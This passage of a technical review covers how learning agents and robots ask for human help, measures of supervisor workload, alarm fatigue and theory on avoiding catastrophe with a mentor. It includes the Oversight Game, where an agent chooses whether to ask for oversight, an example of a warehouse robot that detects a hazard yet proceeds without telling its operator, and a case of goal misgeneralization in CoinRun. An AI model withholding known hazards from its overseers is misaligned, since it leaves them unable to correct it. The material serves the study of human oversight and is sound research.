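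The missing experiment would need to compare four versions of WHIRL with the same dynamics and reward heads: one with both penalties, one with each penalty alone, and one with neither. It would need to measure human effort and count the violations that occur during training. It would also need to include operators who sometimes intervene for reasons other than imminent failure, because if operators step in only when the robot is about to fail, the two penalties could discourage much of the same behavior.

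## Measuring and reducing the human's workload

Yin and colleagues measured human effort as the share of steps that a person controlled, while other papers count requests or takeovers. Each measure covers only part of what the human does, so a method can improve one and make another worse.

| Measure | What it counts | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | How often the agent asks | How long each answer takes |
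| Takeovers | How often the human takes control unasked | How long each one lasts |
| Minutes in control | Time spent steering or correcting the agent | Time spent watching |
| Minutes watching | Time the human must be ready to step in | How tiring the watching is |
| Switches of attention | Changes between the agent and other work | How much work each change brings |
| Reported strain | How demanding the human found the task | Strain the human did not notice or report |

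A request budget like ThriftyDAgger's limits only the first of these. The estimate of human time for Atari included the hours spent judging frames, but not the strain of doing so for that long.

### Fewer requests can take more time

Suppose the warehouse cart asks about every doubtful passage and makes 40 requests in an eight-hour shift. Each request takes the supervisor 3 minutes, and the supervisor does other work in between. A new rule for when to ask halves the requests, but the cart now sometimes drives into danger without asking. The supervisor therefore has to watch it on a screen for the rest of the shift, and takes over four times for 3 minutes each.

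| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 40 | 20 |
| Takeovers | 0 | 4 |
| Minutes answering or in control | 120 | 72 |
| Minutes watching | 0 | 408 |
| Total minutes | 120 | 480 |
| Switches of attention | 80 | 0 |

The new rule saves 48 minutes of answering and control, so it reduces the supervisor's total time only if the cart needs less than 48 minutes of watching, a tenth of the shift. The supervisor no longer has time for other work, which also eliminates the 80 switches to and from it.

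One person could supervise five such carts, which would bring the total down to 96 minutes per cart. But that person would be busy with one cart or another for 360 of the 480 minutes, and could not properly watch the other four during that time.

Researchers usually measure strain with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire that people fill in after a task. They rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how poorly they think they performed, each from 0 to 100. In the simplest version, the score is the average of the six ratings. Ratings of 70, 10, 60, 50, 50 and 30 give a score of 45.

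In the original version, people also compare the six scales in pairs and choose the one in each pair that contributed more to their workload. A scale's weight is the number of times they choose it in the 15 comparisons. With weights of 5, 0, 4, 3, 1 and 2, the same ratings give a score of 57, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. A low score in either version doesn't mean that the person would have noticed a hazard.

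### Asking when help is likely to be useful

*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* measured both help requests and operator strain in the same experiment. A robot explores difficult terrain, and a remote operator can help by placing waypoints on a map for it to follow. At each step, an alert policy determines whether the robot continues alone or requests help.

The researchers trained this policy *offline*, from recordings instead of new trials. They started with 134 simulated runs and added simulated interventions. The network receives the last 100 time steps of the robot's movement and progress, together with maps of nearby obstacles. It makes three kinds of prediction:

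- the long-term value of asking and of continuing
- how much progress the robot would make alone
- how much progress would follow a human intervention

The first prediction determines the choice. The other two help the network learn a useful summary of the situation. Their labels come from the area the robot explored alone or after past interventions.

In training, each step earns 1 if the robot explores new area and −1 if it does not. A request that leads to a useful intervention earns

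$$1 + \frac{10}{1+e^{-\Delta}},$$

where $\Delta$ is the newly explored area. Any progress after the intervention therefore earns more than 6. A request loses 1 if the intervention brings no progress, or if nobody responds and the robot recovers anyway. The reward discourages useless requests, but it does not charge for the human's time when a request helps.

The policy has neither an intervention model nor a constraint model, because it predicts only progress with and without help.

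The researchers first compared their request rule with three others in simulation. Under a fixed rule, the robot asked for help after it had hardly moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for 10 seconds. Under a score rule, it asked when its predicted progress without help was low and predicted helpfulness was high enough. The third rule, LinUCB, estimated the immediate reward of each choice and added a bonus for uncertainty. The simulated novices and experts were based on data from 27 people in an earlier study, and they responded immediately to every request.

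| Simulated operator | Request rule | Explored area (m²) | Recovery time (s) | Area per request (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | Fixed | 190 | 101 | 4.7 |
| Novice | Score | 205 | 64 | 10.8 |
| Novice | LinUCB | 206 | 57 | 13.2 |
| Novice | Learned policy | 217 | 41 | 16.7 |
| Expert | Fixed | 199 | 71 | 8.3 |
| Expert | Score | 219 | 44 | 14.6 |
| Expert | LinUCB | 224 | 39 | 16.8 |
| Expert | Learned policy | 232 | 29 | 21.1 |

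Compared with the fixed rule, the learned policy increased the explored area by 14% with novices and 17% with experts, and cut recovery time by about 59% with both. Requests appear to have fallen from about 40 to 13 with novices and from about 24 to 11 with experts, based on dividing the average explored area by the area explored per request. The estimated drop was larger for novices, although the gain in exploration was similar for both groups.

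A robot that makes progress after an intervention might have recovered alone, so the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations both with and without help. The robot explored 7.7 m² more with help (95% confidence interval: 6.5 to 9.0 m²).

Twenty people then supervised a real four-legged robot, a Boston Dynamics Spot, as it explored an outdoor area. Each completed three ten-minute sessions in random order: one without alerts, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. They also had to check labels on objects the robot had detected, so they could not give the robot their full attention.

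| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | 0 | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by a useful intervention | – | 47% | 63% |
| Explored area (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| NASA-TLX score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

Participants reported the most strain in the condition with no requests. They said alerts reduced the need for constant monitoring, especially while they were busy with the object labels. A well-timed request can thus reduce workload even though it interrupts the person. Total human time could not fall, because every session lasted ten minutes. Ratings of trust and of the alerts' usefulness did not differ significantly between conditions.

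The real participants were mostly novices, so the claim that the policy also suits experts is based on simulated participants. The measures covered exploration, recovery and workload, but not collisions or other violations.

### Handing interventions to a learned helper

With an alert policy, the human still has to provide the help. *UniIntervene* instead trains a helper to take over from a learning robot arm when the arm stops making progress.

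The helper predicts what the cameras would show after the robot's next action, in compressed form, and estimates the value of that outcome. The value is a measure of progress, close to 0 at the start of a task and 1 at completion. A low value alone is not a reason to step in, because a robot often needs a moment to align or regrasp an object. The helper therefore looks at the trend. With $V_t$ for the value at step $t$ and $\Delta V_t$ for its latest change, the *value-risk* is

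$$R_t = (1-V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^i\,\big(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\big).$$

Each term measures how far progress at one of the last eight steps fell short of 0.005, and recent steps count more. A network learns to predict $R_t$, and the method converts the prediction into a score between 0 and 1. It intervenes at a score of 0.5, which corresponds to a value-risk of zero.

Suppose the current value is 0.3. If it has not changed for eight steps, the value-risk is about 0.02 and the helper intervenes. If it has risen by 0.01 at every step, the value-risk is about −0.02 and the helper does not intervene. The value-risk is still negative if the value drops by 0.01 once after seven such rises.

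The helper recovers by searching a memory of earlier runs. Each entry pairs a difficult situation with a better one that the robot reached later. The helper picks the entry whose difficult situation most resembles the current one. A second policy, trained to imitate the movements between such pairs, then steers the arm towards the better situation for eight steps. The human can still take over if the robot does something unsafe or reaches a situation the helper cannot handle.

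*UniIntervene++* replaces the fixed trigger with a scheduler that keeps learning as the robot trains. The scheduler chooses among three controllers:

- the robot's own policy
- a correction that steers the arm back towards a demonstrated path
- a program that combines movements and gripper actions for the task, using estimated positions of the objects

The scheduler learns the long-term value of each choice from the task reward, minus penalties for using either form of help and for using any controller for a long time. When a controller finishes, the scheduler chooses again, so it also decides when to give control back.

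A scheduler that finds a reliable helper early might keep using it and never test whether the robot has improved. UniIntervene++ therefore sets aside periods in which the robot acts without automated help. These periods grow longer if the robot keeps making enough progress along the demonstrated path, and shorter if it strays too far or someone has to stop it for safety. In one task that required moving a ring, the robot's own policy was in control 36% of the time at first and 91% at the end.

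Both papers used HIL-SERL, a method in which an operator corrects the robot during reinforcement learning, as a baseline. Each tested five tasks on a real arm:

| Experiment | Method | Success after training | Steps controlled by a human in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% |
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL with failure prediction and recovery | 77% | 24.6% |
| UniIntervene | HIL-SERL with UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% |
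| UniIntervene++ | HIL-SERL | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene++ | AutoSERL, with automated help from one demonstration | 73.7% | 14.3% |
| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | UniIntervene++ | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The reduction in human control is more convincing than the gain in success rate. UniIntervene raised the success rate by 7 percentage points in its own experiment, but with 100 test runs per method, the difference could be due to chance. In the later experiment, which used a partly different set of tasks, its success rate only equalled that of HIL-SERL.

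Under UniIntervene++, a program provided nearly all of the robot's help, but the total amount of help did not fall. Assistance controlled 56% of training steps, slightly more than the human share under HIL-SERL. When the researchers removed the task program in two tasks and provided no human help, success fell to zero. The human intervention rate does not include the effort of preparing such a program and the demonstrations.

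The workload measure also leaves out time spent watching the robot. Training the arm to move the ring took 131 minutes, and the human controlled 0.3% of the steps, or about 24 seconds. If someone has to be ready to stop the arm throughout, that person still spends over two hours at the robot.

Neither paper reports the number of safety violations. UniIntervene targets runs that are safe but unproductive, and its "risk" is the risk of a stall. Like SPARQ, it can miss an unsafe action that brings progress, such as pushing a memory module into its slot with too much force. Only the human override protects against this, and a low rate of human control does not show that violations were rare.

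### The Oversight Game

A supervisor who rarely has to step in may change how closely they watch. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) models both the agent's choices and the human's. At each step, a fixed policy proposes an action, and the agent chooses to *play* (carry it out) or to *ask*. At the same time, the human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee*. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the agent down. Otherwise the proposed action goes ahead, so the game includes help requests but no unrequested interventions.

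The main guarantee is that if switching from asking to playing in one state does not lower the agent's expected value, it does not lower the human's either.

The guarantee rests on two assumptions. The first is that the interaction is a *Markov potential game*, in which a single function $\Phi$ captures how each player's own choices affect that player's value:

$$V^{\text{agent}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}}, \pi_{\text{human}}) + U^{\text{agent}}(\pi_{\text{human}}),$$
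$$V^{\text{human}} = \Phi(\pi_{\text{agent}}, \pi_{\text{human}}) + U^{\text{human}}(\pi_{\text{agent}}).$$

The second, the *ask-burden assumption*, is that $U^{\text{human}}$ does not fall when the agent plays instead of asking, meaning that the human gets no separate benefit from being asked.

In the proof, the human's policy stays the same, so $U^{\text{agent}}$ does too. Therefore, if the agent's value does not fall, neither does $\Phi$. The human's value is $\Phi$ plus a term that also does not fall, so the human's value cannot fall.

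The simplest way to satisfy both assumptions is to give the agent and the human the same reward, which makes the guarantee obvious. If each player's reward can instead differ from a shared reward by up to $\kappa$ at every step, the human can lose at most $4\kappa/(1-\gamma)$. With $\kappa = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, this bound is 40, which offers little protection if the penalty for a violation is 50.

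The theorem is also about true expected values, not the agent's estimates, so an overconfident agent can believe that playing is better when it is worse for both players. The ask-burden assumption can fail, for example if regular questions keep a supervisor alert.

Overman and Bayati tested the game in a 10-by-12 grid. They trained the fixed policy to reach a goal and then placed lava at three points on its route. The shared reward subtracted 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If only the next step counts, asking is worthwhile when the chance of entering lava exceeds 0.4%. The human corrected the policy by choosing a random move that avoided lava, so the human could recognise danger but did not know the way to the goal.

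The rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 training rounds. The rates of asking and overseeing fell from about 50% to 28.2%, and the agent still reached the goal. However, the "human" was a second learned policy with the same reward as the agent. In a further test with software tasks, both players were language models, and they learned to ask and oversee at nearly all risky steps and only a few safe ones. These experiments show that two programs can learn to coordinate, but people may not adapt in the same way or share the reward the designer writes down.

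### What a request tells the supervisor

Asking is useful only if the supervisor responds. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives an example in which a robot knows about a danger and still does not ask. A warehouse robot plans to take an item from a high shelf, and its sensors detect that a bracket is about to give way. The operator cannot see this. She knows only that 30% of such situations are hazardous. To her, the planned movement is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it is not, so its expected value is

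$$0.7 \times 430 - 0.3 \times 840 = 49.$$

The human would let the robot continue even if it asked, because 49 is better than the 0 she would get from stopping it. Asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, so the robot makes the dangerous movement without asking.

The failure disappears if both sides take a request to mean that the robot has found a hazard. The operator then stops the robot, and the team loses 100 instead of an average of 840. In a partial analysis of repeated decisions, Tong shows that the operator can also learn from the outcomes of earlier actions, or treat one request as a reason to oversee in the next round.

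False alarms weaken this signal. With these values, the operator should stop the robot only if the chance of a hazard is above 34%. Suppose 2% of shelves are hazardous and the robot asks about every hazardous one. If it also asks about more than 4% of the sound shelves, the chance that a request involves a hazard falls below 34%, and the operator has reason to ignore requests.

### Attention when alarms are often false or hazards are rare

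Research on alarms suggests that people respond less after false ones, although the size of the effect varies. According to *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation*, designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to avoid missing a critical event. Most alarms are then false, so operators lose trust and respond more slowly or less often. Researchers call this the *cry wolf* phenomenon.

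*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found that drivers who had received at least one false warning moved over more slowly for a later emergency vehicle than drivers who had received only true warnings. Drivers with two false warnings did no worse than those with one. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies that examined alerts, and 30 of them reported mainly negative effects. Some hospital staff ignored alarms or switched them off.

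The evidence on how false alarms affect people's responses is mixed. Participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored warnings whether the system was more or less reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied at similar rates despite different numbers of false alarms. A designer therefore has to measure how false requests affect missed responses for the specific people and task, rather than assume a fixed relation.

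When an agent asks for help less often and makes fewer errors, the remaining errors become easier to overlook, because people tend to miss things that rarely appear. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes a simulated baggage check in which people's miss rate was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, cite studies in which rarity alone raised the miss rate from 10% to between 30% and 40%.

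Violations can increase even when the cart becomes safer and the supervisor steps in less. Suppose the warehouse cart at first proposes 20 unsafe actions in every 1,000, and the supervisor misses 10% of them, or 2. The cart then improves and proposes only 10, but the supervisor's miss rate rises to 35%. Violations rise to 3.5, while justified stops fall from 18 to 6.5. These miss rates come from people searching images, so the effect on someone supervising a moving robot may be larger or smaller.

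Researchers disagree about what causes the misses. Caruso and colleagues attribute them mainly to a change in how much evidence people need before they report a target, not to a reduced ability to see it. Feedback can strengthen this change, because people who are told after every answer that there was no target stop expecting one. In several studies of practical tasks, the effect disappeared without feedback. A supervisor who learns after each stop that it was unnecessary may therefore become more reluctant to stop the cart.

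*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) gives a different explanation. Sixty people searched for a T among L shapes, with a T on either 10% or 50% of trials and no feedback. After a quarter of the trials, the program asked whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when the T was rare. If mind wandering is the main cause, telling supervisors how common hazards are will help less than having them watch for shorter periods.

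*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* notes that even trained radiologists and airport screeners miss targets more often when they are rare, and that earlier attempts to reduce this effect have had little success. One idea is to insert artificial hazards for the supervisor to find. Caruso and colleagues found in experiments that short blocks with many targets and feedback made people more willing to report rare targets afterwards. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserted test cases did not improve sensitivity over double screening, in which two people check each image. For a supervised robot, a second observer would double the time spent watching.

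## Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

Intervention models and constraint models learn from situations that have already occurred. In a new situation, either can be badly wrong without warning, as when the Road Runner agent waited in a corner of the screen that the Blocker's training images did not cover. ThriftyDAgger asks for help in novel states but offers no guarantee, and Feldman and colleagues' conformal guarantee holds only if new runs resemble the old ones. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study when an agent can avoid irreparable mistakes by asking about whatever is unfamiliar.

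### A mentor and a limited number of questions

In each round $t$, the agent observes its situation $x_t$, such as the cart's sensor readings at a fork. It either chooses an action $y_t$ itself or asks a mentor to show what they would do and copies it. The payoff $\mu_t(x_t,y_t)$ is the probability that the round passes without a catastrophe, given that none has happened before. Multiplying the payoffs gives the probability of avoiding catastrophe over all rounds. A cart that is 99.9% safe in each of 1,000 rounds has only a 37% chance of getting through all of them.

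The agent's *regret* is the gap between the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe and its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t\big(x_t,\pi^m(x_t)\big) - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(x_t,y_t),$$

where $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy and $T$ is the number of rounds. If the mentor would get through with probability 99% and the agent with 96%, the regret is 0.03. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to approach zero as $T$ grows, and the share of rounds with a question to approach zero as well.

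Most theory of this kind requires only that the *average* loss per round approach zero, which is too weak here. Suppose an agent takes an extra $1/\sqrt{T}$ risk of catastrophe in each of $T$ rounds. The risk per round is 10% over 100 rounds and only 1% over 10,000, so the average improves. But the chance of avoiding catastrophe throughout falls from about 1 in 38,000 to practically nothing.

The agent learns to predict the mentor's actions and measures how close its situation is to ones it has already asked about. It never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a collision happened but not how probable it was. It has no intervention model, since the mentor acts only on request, and no constraint model, since it never estimates how dangerous an action is.

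### Why a limited number of questions can fail

Plaut and colleagues first prove that for any algorithm whose rate of asking approaches zero, there are environments in which its regret approaches 1, the worst possible value, even though the mentor is perfectly safe. In these environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof represents each situation as a number between 0 and 1, allows two possible actions, and divides the range into $f$ equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other carries a small risk that rises from zero at the section's edges to $L/(2f)$ in the middle, where $L$ limits how quickly risk can change. The safe action can differ between sections, so asking for help in one section doesn't show which action is safe in another.

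Suppose the agent acts for a million rounds, may ask 1,000 questions, and $L = 1$. If the safe action in each section is random, the agent guesses wrongly about half the time in sections where it has not asked. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe then depends on the number of sections:

| Sections | Sections without a question | Average risk of a wrong action | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
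| 1,000 | 0 | 0.025% | 100% |
| 10,000 | at least 9,000 | 0.0025% | about 0.001% |
| 1,000,000 | at least 999,000 | 0.000025% | about 88% |

With 1,000 sections, the agent can ask once in each. With a million, it has to guess in nearly all of them, but each mistake is almost harmless. With 10,000, it has too few questions to cover every section, and its mistakes are still harmful enough to add up. When the rate of asking approaches zero, the number of rounds grows faster than the number of questions, so the number of sections can be larger than the number of questions but smaller than the number of rounds.

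This worst-case result means that no limited schedule of questions can be safe in every environment. It does not imply that a cart in an ordinary warehouse will probably crash. The environments in the proof are difficult because the mentor's behaviour has no overall pattern that an agent could learn.

### When risk and questions can both shrink

The positive result restricts the mentor's policy to a class that an agent could learn if mistakes were harmless. Theorists measure how hard a class is to learn by its *VC dimension*. With two actions, this is the size of the largest set of situations where every possible combination of actions matches some policy in the class. Suppose the mentor drives through any passage wider than some fixed width, which the agent doesn't know, and otherwise takes the detour. For a single passage, some policies of this kind drive through and others take the detour.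 But none drives through a narrow passage and avoids a wider one, so the VC dimension is 1.

A finite VC dimension is enough if the situations vary somewhat at random. An opponent who chose every passage could always present a width between the narrowest the mentor is known to accept and the widest the mentor is known to reject, and the agent might never stop making mistakes. Plaut and colleagues rule this out by limiting how concentrated the distribution of situations can be in any small region. Without that limit, they require a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure that allows for an opponent who adapts to the agent. Under either condition, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking approach zero.

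The algorithm begins with a finite list of policies that approximates the class and gives each policy the same weight. In every round, it then does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it asks the mentor whatever the situation. It lowers the weights of policies that disagree with the answer, relative to those that agree.
2. It selects a policy. If it has just asked, it picks one that matches the mentor's answer as well as possible. Otherwise, it picks one at random in proportion to the weights.
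3. It looks up the nearest situation in its memory for which the mentor chose the action that this policy proposes.
4. If that situation is further away than a threshold, it asks the mentor, copies the answer and stores the situation and the answer in its memory. If not, it carries out the proposed action.

The weighting method is a version of Hedge, a standard algorithm for learning which of several policies to follow. The added memory check protects against catastrophe.

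For the cart, suppose that only the width of the passage matters and the threshold is 0.10 metres. The memory contains two answers from the mentor, who drove through when the passage was 1.50 metres wide and took the detour when it was 0.90 metres wide.

| New passage | Proposed action | Nearest stored width with that action | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.45 m | Drive through | 1.50 m | 0.05 m | Drives through |
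| 1.30 m | Drive through | 1.50 m | 0.20 m | Asks |
| 0.95 m | Take the detour | 0.90 m | 0.05 m | Takes the detour |
| 0.95 m | Drive through | 1.50 m | 0.55 m | Asks |

The last row shows why the algorithm compares only situations with the same action. The passage is almost as narrow as one in memory, but the mentor did not drive through that one, so it is no evidence that driving through is safe.

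Hedge limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the memory check limits how dangerous each one is. If the risk of copying an old answer rises by at most 2 percentage points per metre of difference in width, a mistake within the 0.1-metre threshold adds at most 0.2 points. Twenty such mistakes reduce the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 4 points. A smaller threshold makes mistakes safer but makes the agent ask for help more often, so the algorithm bases the threshold on the number of rounds. The same limit applies to the sum of the payoffs, which matters if smaller irreparable harms accumulate instead of one event ending the run.

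### What the guarantee assumes

The guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor. If the mentor would eventually cause a catastrophe, an agent that matches the mentor may do so too. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications where no mentor is almost always safe. They also assume that the mentor follows a fixed policy and always answers before the agent has to act. A supervisor who gets distracted or changes their mind does not meet these assumptions, and a cart that is already sliding may not have time to ask.

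Knowledge must also carry over between similar situations. Plaut and colleagues call this *local generalization* and express it as

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

The left side is the change in safety if the agent, in situation $x$, copies what the mentor did in situation $x'$. This change can be at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $x'$. Some assumption of this kind is necessary. If every departure from the mentor's action were fatal, the agent would have to avoid every mistake, and Plaut and colleagues prove that it could not, even with a learnable policy class and randomly varying situations.

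Whether the assumption holds depends on how the agent describes its situation. If the cart's description contains only the width of the passage, an empty passage and one with a worker kneeling in it can be at distance zero, even though driving through is safe in one and dangerous in the other. The algorithm would treat the occupied passage as familiar, and the cart would drive in. A description that includes whether anyone is present would distinguish the two.

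The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or have the full description, but it needs a correct distance to the nearest stored situation, which amounts to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Researchers have built many imperfect ones, usually called out-of-distribution detectors, but the theorem doesn't cover the errors these detectors make.

### Adding reward when mistakes are irreversible

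An agent that avoids every catastrophe may still be useless, like the parked cart. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to an agent that must also earn reward in a Markov decision process. Some states may be impossible to leave, nobody resets the agent, and there may be infinitely many states.

In their example of the difficulty, one action leads to high reward forever ("Heaven") and the other to low reward forever ("Hell"). The agent cannot tell which is which without trying one, unless it can ask a mentor who knows.

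Some earlier theories measure regret by comparing the agent with a good policy that starts from whatever state the agent has reached. An agent in Hell then has no regret, because nothing it could do there would earn more. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the total rewards of the mentor and the agent when each runs separately from the same starting state, so a wrong choice at the start adds to the agent's regret for the rest of the run.

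Under conditions on learnability and similarity like those in the earlier theorem, the average reward gap per step and the rate of asking both provably approach zero. This guarantee is weaker than the one for catastrophe because the total gap can still grow. For example, an agent that loses 100 units of reward over 10,000 steps has an average gap of 0.01, while one that loses 1,000 units over a million steps has an average gap of 0.001.

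The proof connects the two guarantees without changing the algorithm. Because the agent never observes payoffs, the limit on its catastrophe regret holds for every payoff function that satisfies local generalization, so Plaut and colleagues can choose payoffs that represent the chance of moving into a particular set of states. If the agent does nearly as well as the mentor for all such payoffs, it must also reach the same states with nearly the same probabilities. When the reward at each step is between 0 and 1, the gap in total reward is at most $T+1$ times the limit on catastrophe regret in its additive form. With a limit of 0.01 and 1,000 steps, the agent's total reward is at most about 10 below the mentor's, out of a possible 1,000.

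The mentor's skill therefore matters for reward as well as safety. If the mentor always takes the detour, a cart that does the same satisfies the theorem.

The second theorem also allows the agent to use any learning method with a proven limit on its mistakes in settings where mistakes are harmless, and then add the check for unfamiliar situations. This is still far from a guarantee for a neural network. The algorithm must be given a policy class that contains the mentor's policy, and it has to keep a weight for each policy on its list. Under the bound in the 2024 paper, a class of VC dimension 10 could need a list of about $10^{36}$ policies for an approximation error of 1%. Gradient descent on an ordinary neural network adjusts a single policy instead of weighting a list, and the theorem places no limit on that policy's mistakes.

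The number of questions also grows quickly with $n$, the number of features that describe a situation. The table shows how many times longer the agent must run before the main factor in the bound on its rate of asking falls by half, leaving out logarithms and constants:

| Features | 2024 theorem | 2025 theorem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | about 4 trillion | about 4 million |

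Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest starting with recorded data so that the agent does not need to cover the whole space with questions. Covering it would be difficult for inputs such as camera images, which have thousands of pixels. The theorems show that safe learning with few questions is possible in principle, and what a practical system would have to approximate. The hardest part is probably the measure of similarity, which experiments with neural networks have tested.

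### An agent that asks after it has passed the coin

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested requests for help in CoinRun, a video game in which the agent runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test levels. An agent trained this way tends to run to the right-hand wall and ignore the coin. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in new situations.

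A second agent, trained on the test levels, played the mentor. When the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its next action. The agent did not learn from the answers. Trinh and colleagues compared several ways of deciding when to ask, over 1,000 levels each:

- Five rules used the agent's probabilities for its possible actions. For example, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability, or when the probabilities were spread widely.
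- Two rules used Deep SVDD, a detector that trains a network to place familiar observations close to a central point and treats distant ones as unusual. One version received the screen image and the other received the agent's internal features, the numbers its network computes from the image.
- A random rule asked with a fixed probability at every step.

None of these rules uses an intervention model or a constraint model. Uncertainty or unfamiliarity takes their place.

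The agent collected more coins with every rule than it did alone. The five rules based on action probabilities did about equally well, and Deep SVDD did better, especially with the internal features. But random asking clearly beat the five probability rules and did about as well as Deep SVDD at the same rate of asking.

The timing of the requests helps explain this result. With the probability rules, the agent rarely asked for help when it met the coin in the middle of a level, because it was confident in the wrong goal. It asked mostly at the right-hand wall, where the coin would have been in training, and by then it had already made its mistake. Random requests were spread over the whole level. If the agent takes 50 steps to reach the coin and asks at 10% of them, it receives about five of the mentor's moves on the way. If it asks mostly at the wall, it may receive none before reaching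 the coin.

To find out how much better a rule could do, Trinh and colleagues also trained two request policies directly on the test levels, with access to the mentor. Such policies are not usable in practice, because they need to know the new situations in advance, but they show what is achievable. Both did far better than every other rule, and better than the mentor playing alone. They asked for help in different places:

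| Information used to decide | Steps with a request when the coin was present | Steps with a request when it was absent |
|---|---|---|
| Screen image | 11.4% | 0% |
| Agent's internal features | 6.1% | 13.4% |

The policy with access to the image learned to ask for help when the coin appeared. The policy with only the agent's features asked for help near ledges, where coins often were, even when there was no coin. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the features probably don't represent the coin at all. The agent could earn full reward in training by running right, so its network didn't need to track the coin.

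This is the same problem as the cart that describes a passage only by its width. If two situations have nearly the same internal features, a distance measured in those features will be small even if the situations require different actions. Plaut and colleagues' algorithm could then treat the level as familiar and let the agent run past the coin. A detector that receives the whole image avoids this loss of information, but the coin takes up so few pixels that ordinary changes in the background can be larger than the change that matters.

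The experiment covers only one game and one training algorithm. Missing a coin is a failure at the task rather than a violation of a safety constraint, and the score does not separate it from fatal collisions with monsters. Even so, the result is a direct reason not to treat an agent's confidence as evidence that it understands a new situation.

### No reliable rule across nineteen environments

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) later introduced a larger test, YRC-Bench, a benchmark for learning to yield and request control. At each step, a request rule gives control either to the agent, called the novice, or to an expert. The novice has mastered its training tasks and then faces unfamiliar ones. It never works with the expert before the test, so its request rule cannot learn from the expert's help.

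The 19 environments are three sets of grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. The unfamiliar versions have larger mazes, harder levels, or objects with new shapes and colours. The experts are trained agents in the mazes and games, and hand-written programs in the robot tasks.

The score subtracts a penalty for every step under the expert's control. The penalty is $\alpha$ times the expert's average reward per step, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Suppose the expert earns 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the penalty is 0.1 for each step of help, so a novice that earns 10 points with 20 steps of help scores 8. Danesh and colleagues combine the scores for several values of $\alpha$, because help is more burdensome in some applications than in others.

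The designer still has to choose a threshold for asking, but has no access to the new tasks or the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the test conditions by training a weaker novice on less data. On the training tasks, the weaker agent acts as the novice and the real novice acts as the expert. The designer then selects the threshold that works best for this pair.

The study compared 23 methods and evaluated more than 2,600 rules for requesting help. No method was best in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random again beat more complicated methods in several. Rules based on the novice's action scores outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 environments, though they had not in the earlier CoinRun experiment.

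Choosing the threshold with access to the real test conditions brought little improvement in most environments, but replacing the simple rules with a neural network trained on the test tasks brought substantial gains in 10 of the 19. A threshold on a single score is therefore often too crude, however well the designer sets it. In 15 environments, the network did better with the raw observation than with only the novice's features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues infer that an agent trained only to act alone learns little about its own limits that a request rule could easily use.

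Simple rules for when to ask for help came close to the trained network in three environments. In LavaGap, a maze with fatal lava, the novice was confident on ordinary moves and uncertain at the lava's edge, so uncertainty was a useful signal. But no simple rule came close in the robot tasks. On a packing task, the best rule scored 0.73, while the weakest version of the network scored 0.83. In the other four tasks, the network led by at least 21% to 40%, depending on the task.

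These figures may understate how hard the problem is. The benchmark excluded environments in which Danesh and colleagues could not construct a suitable weak novice, and their method of choosing thresholds had worked poorly in many of those. The method also requires some knowledge of how well the real novice performs on the new tasks. The experts never tire or give inconsistent answers, the penalty for each step of help is fixed within a run, and the score combines reward and help without counting safety violations separately.

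### Later work on when to ask

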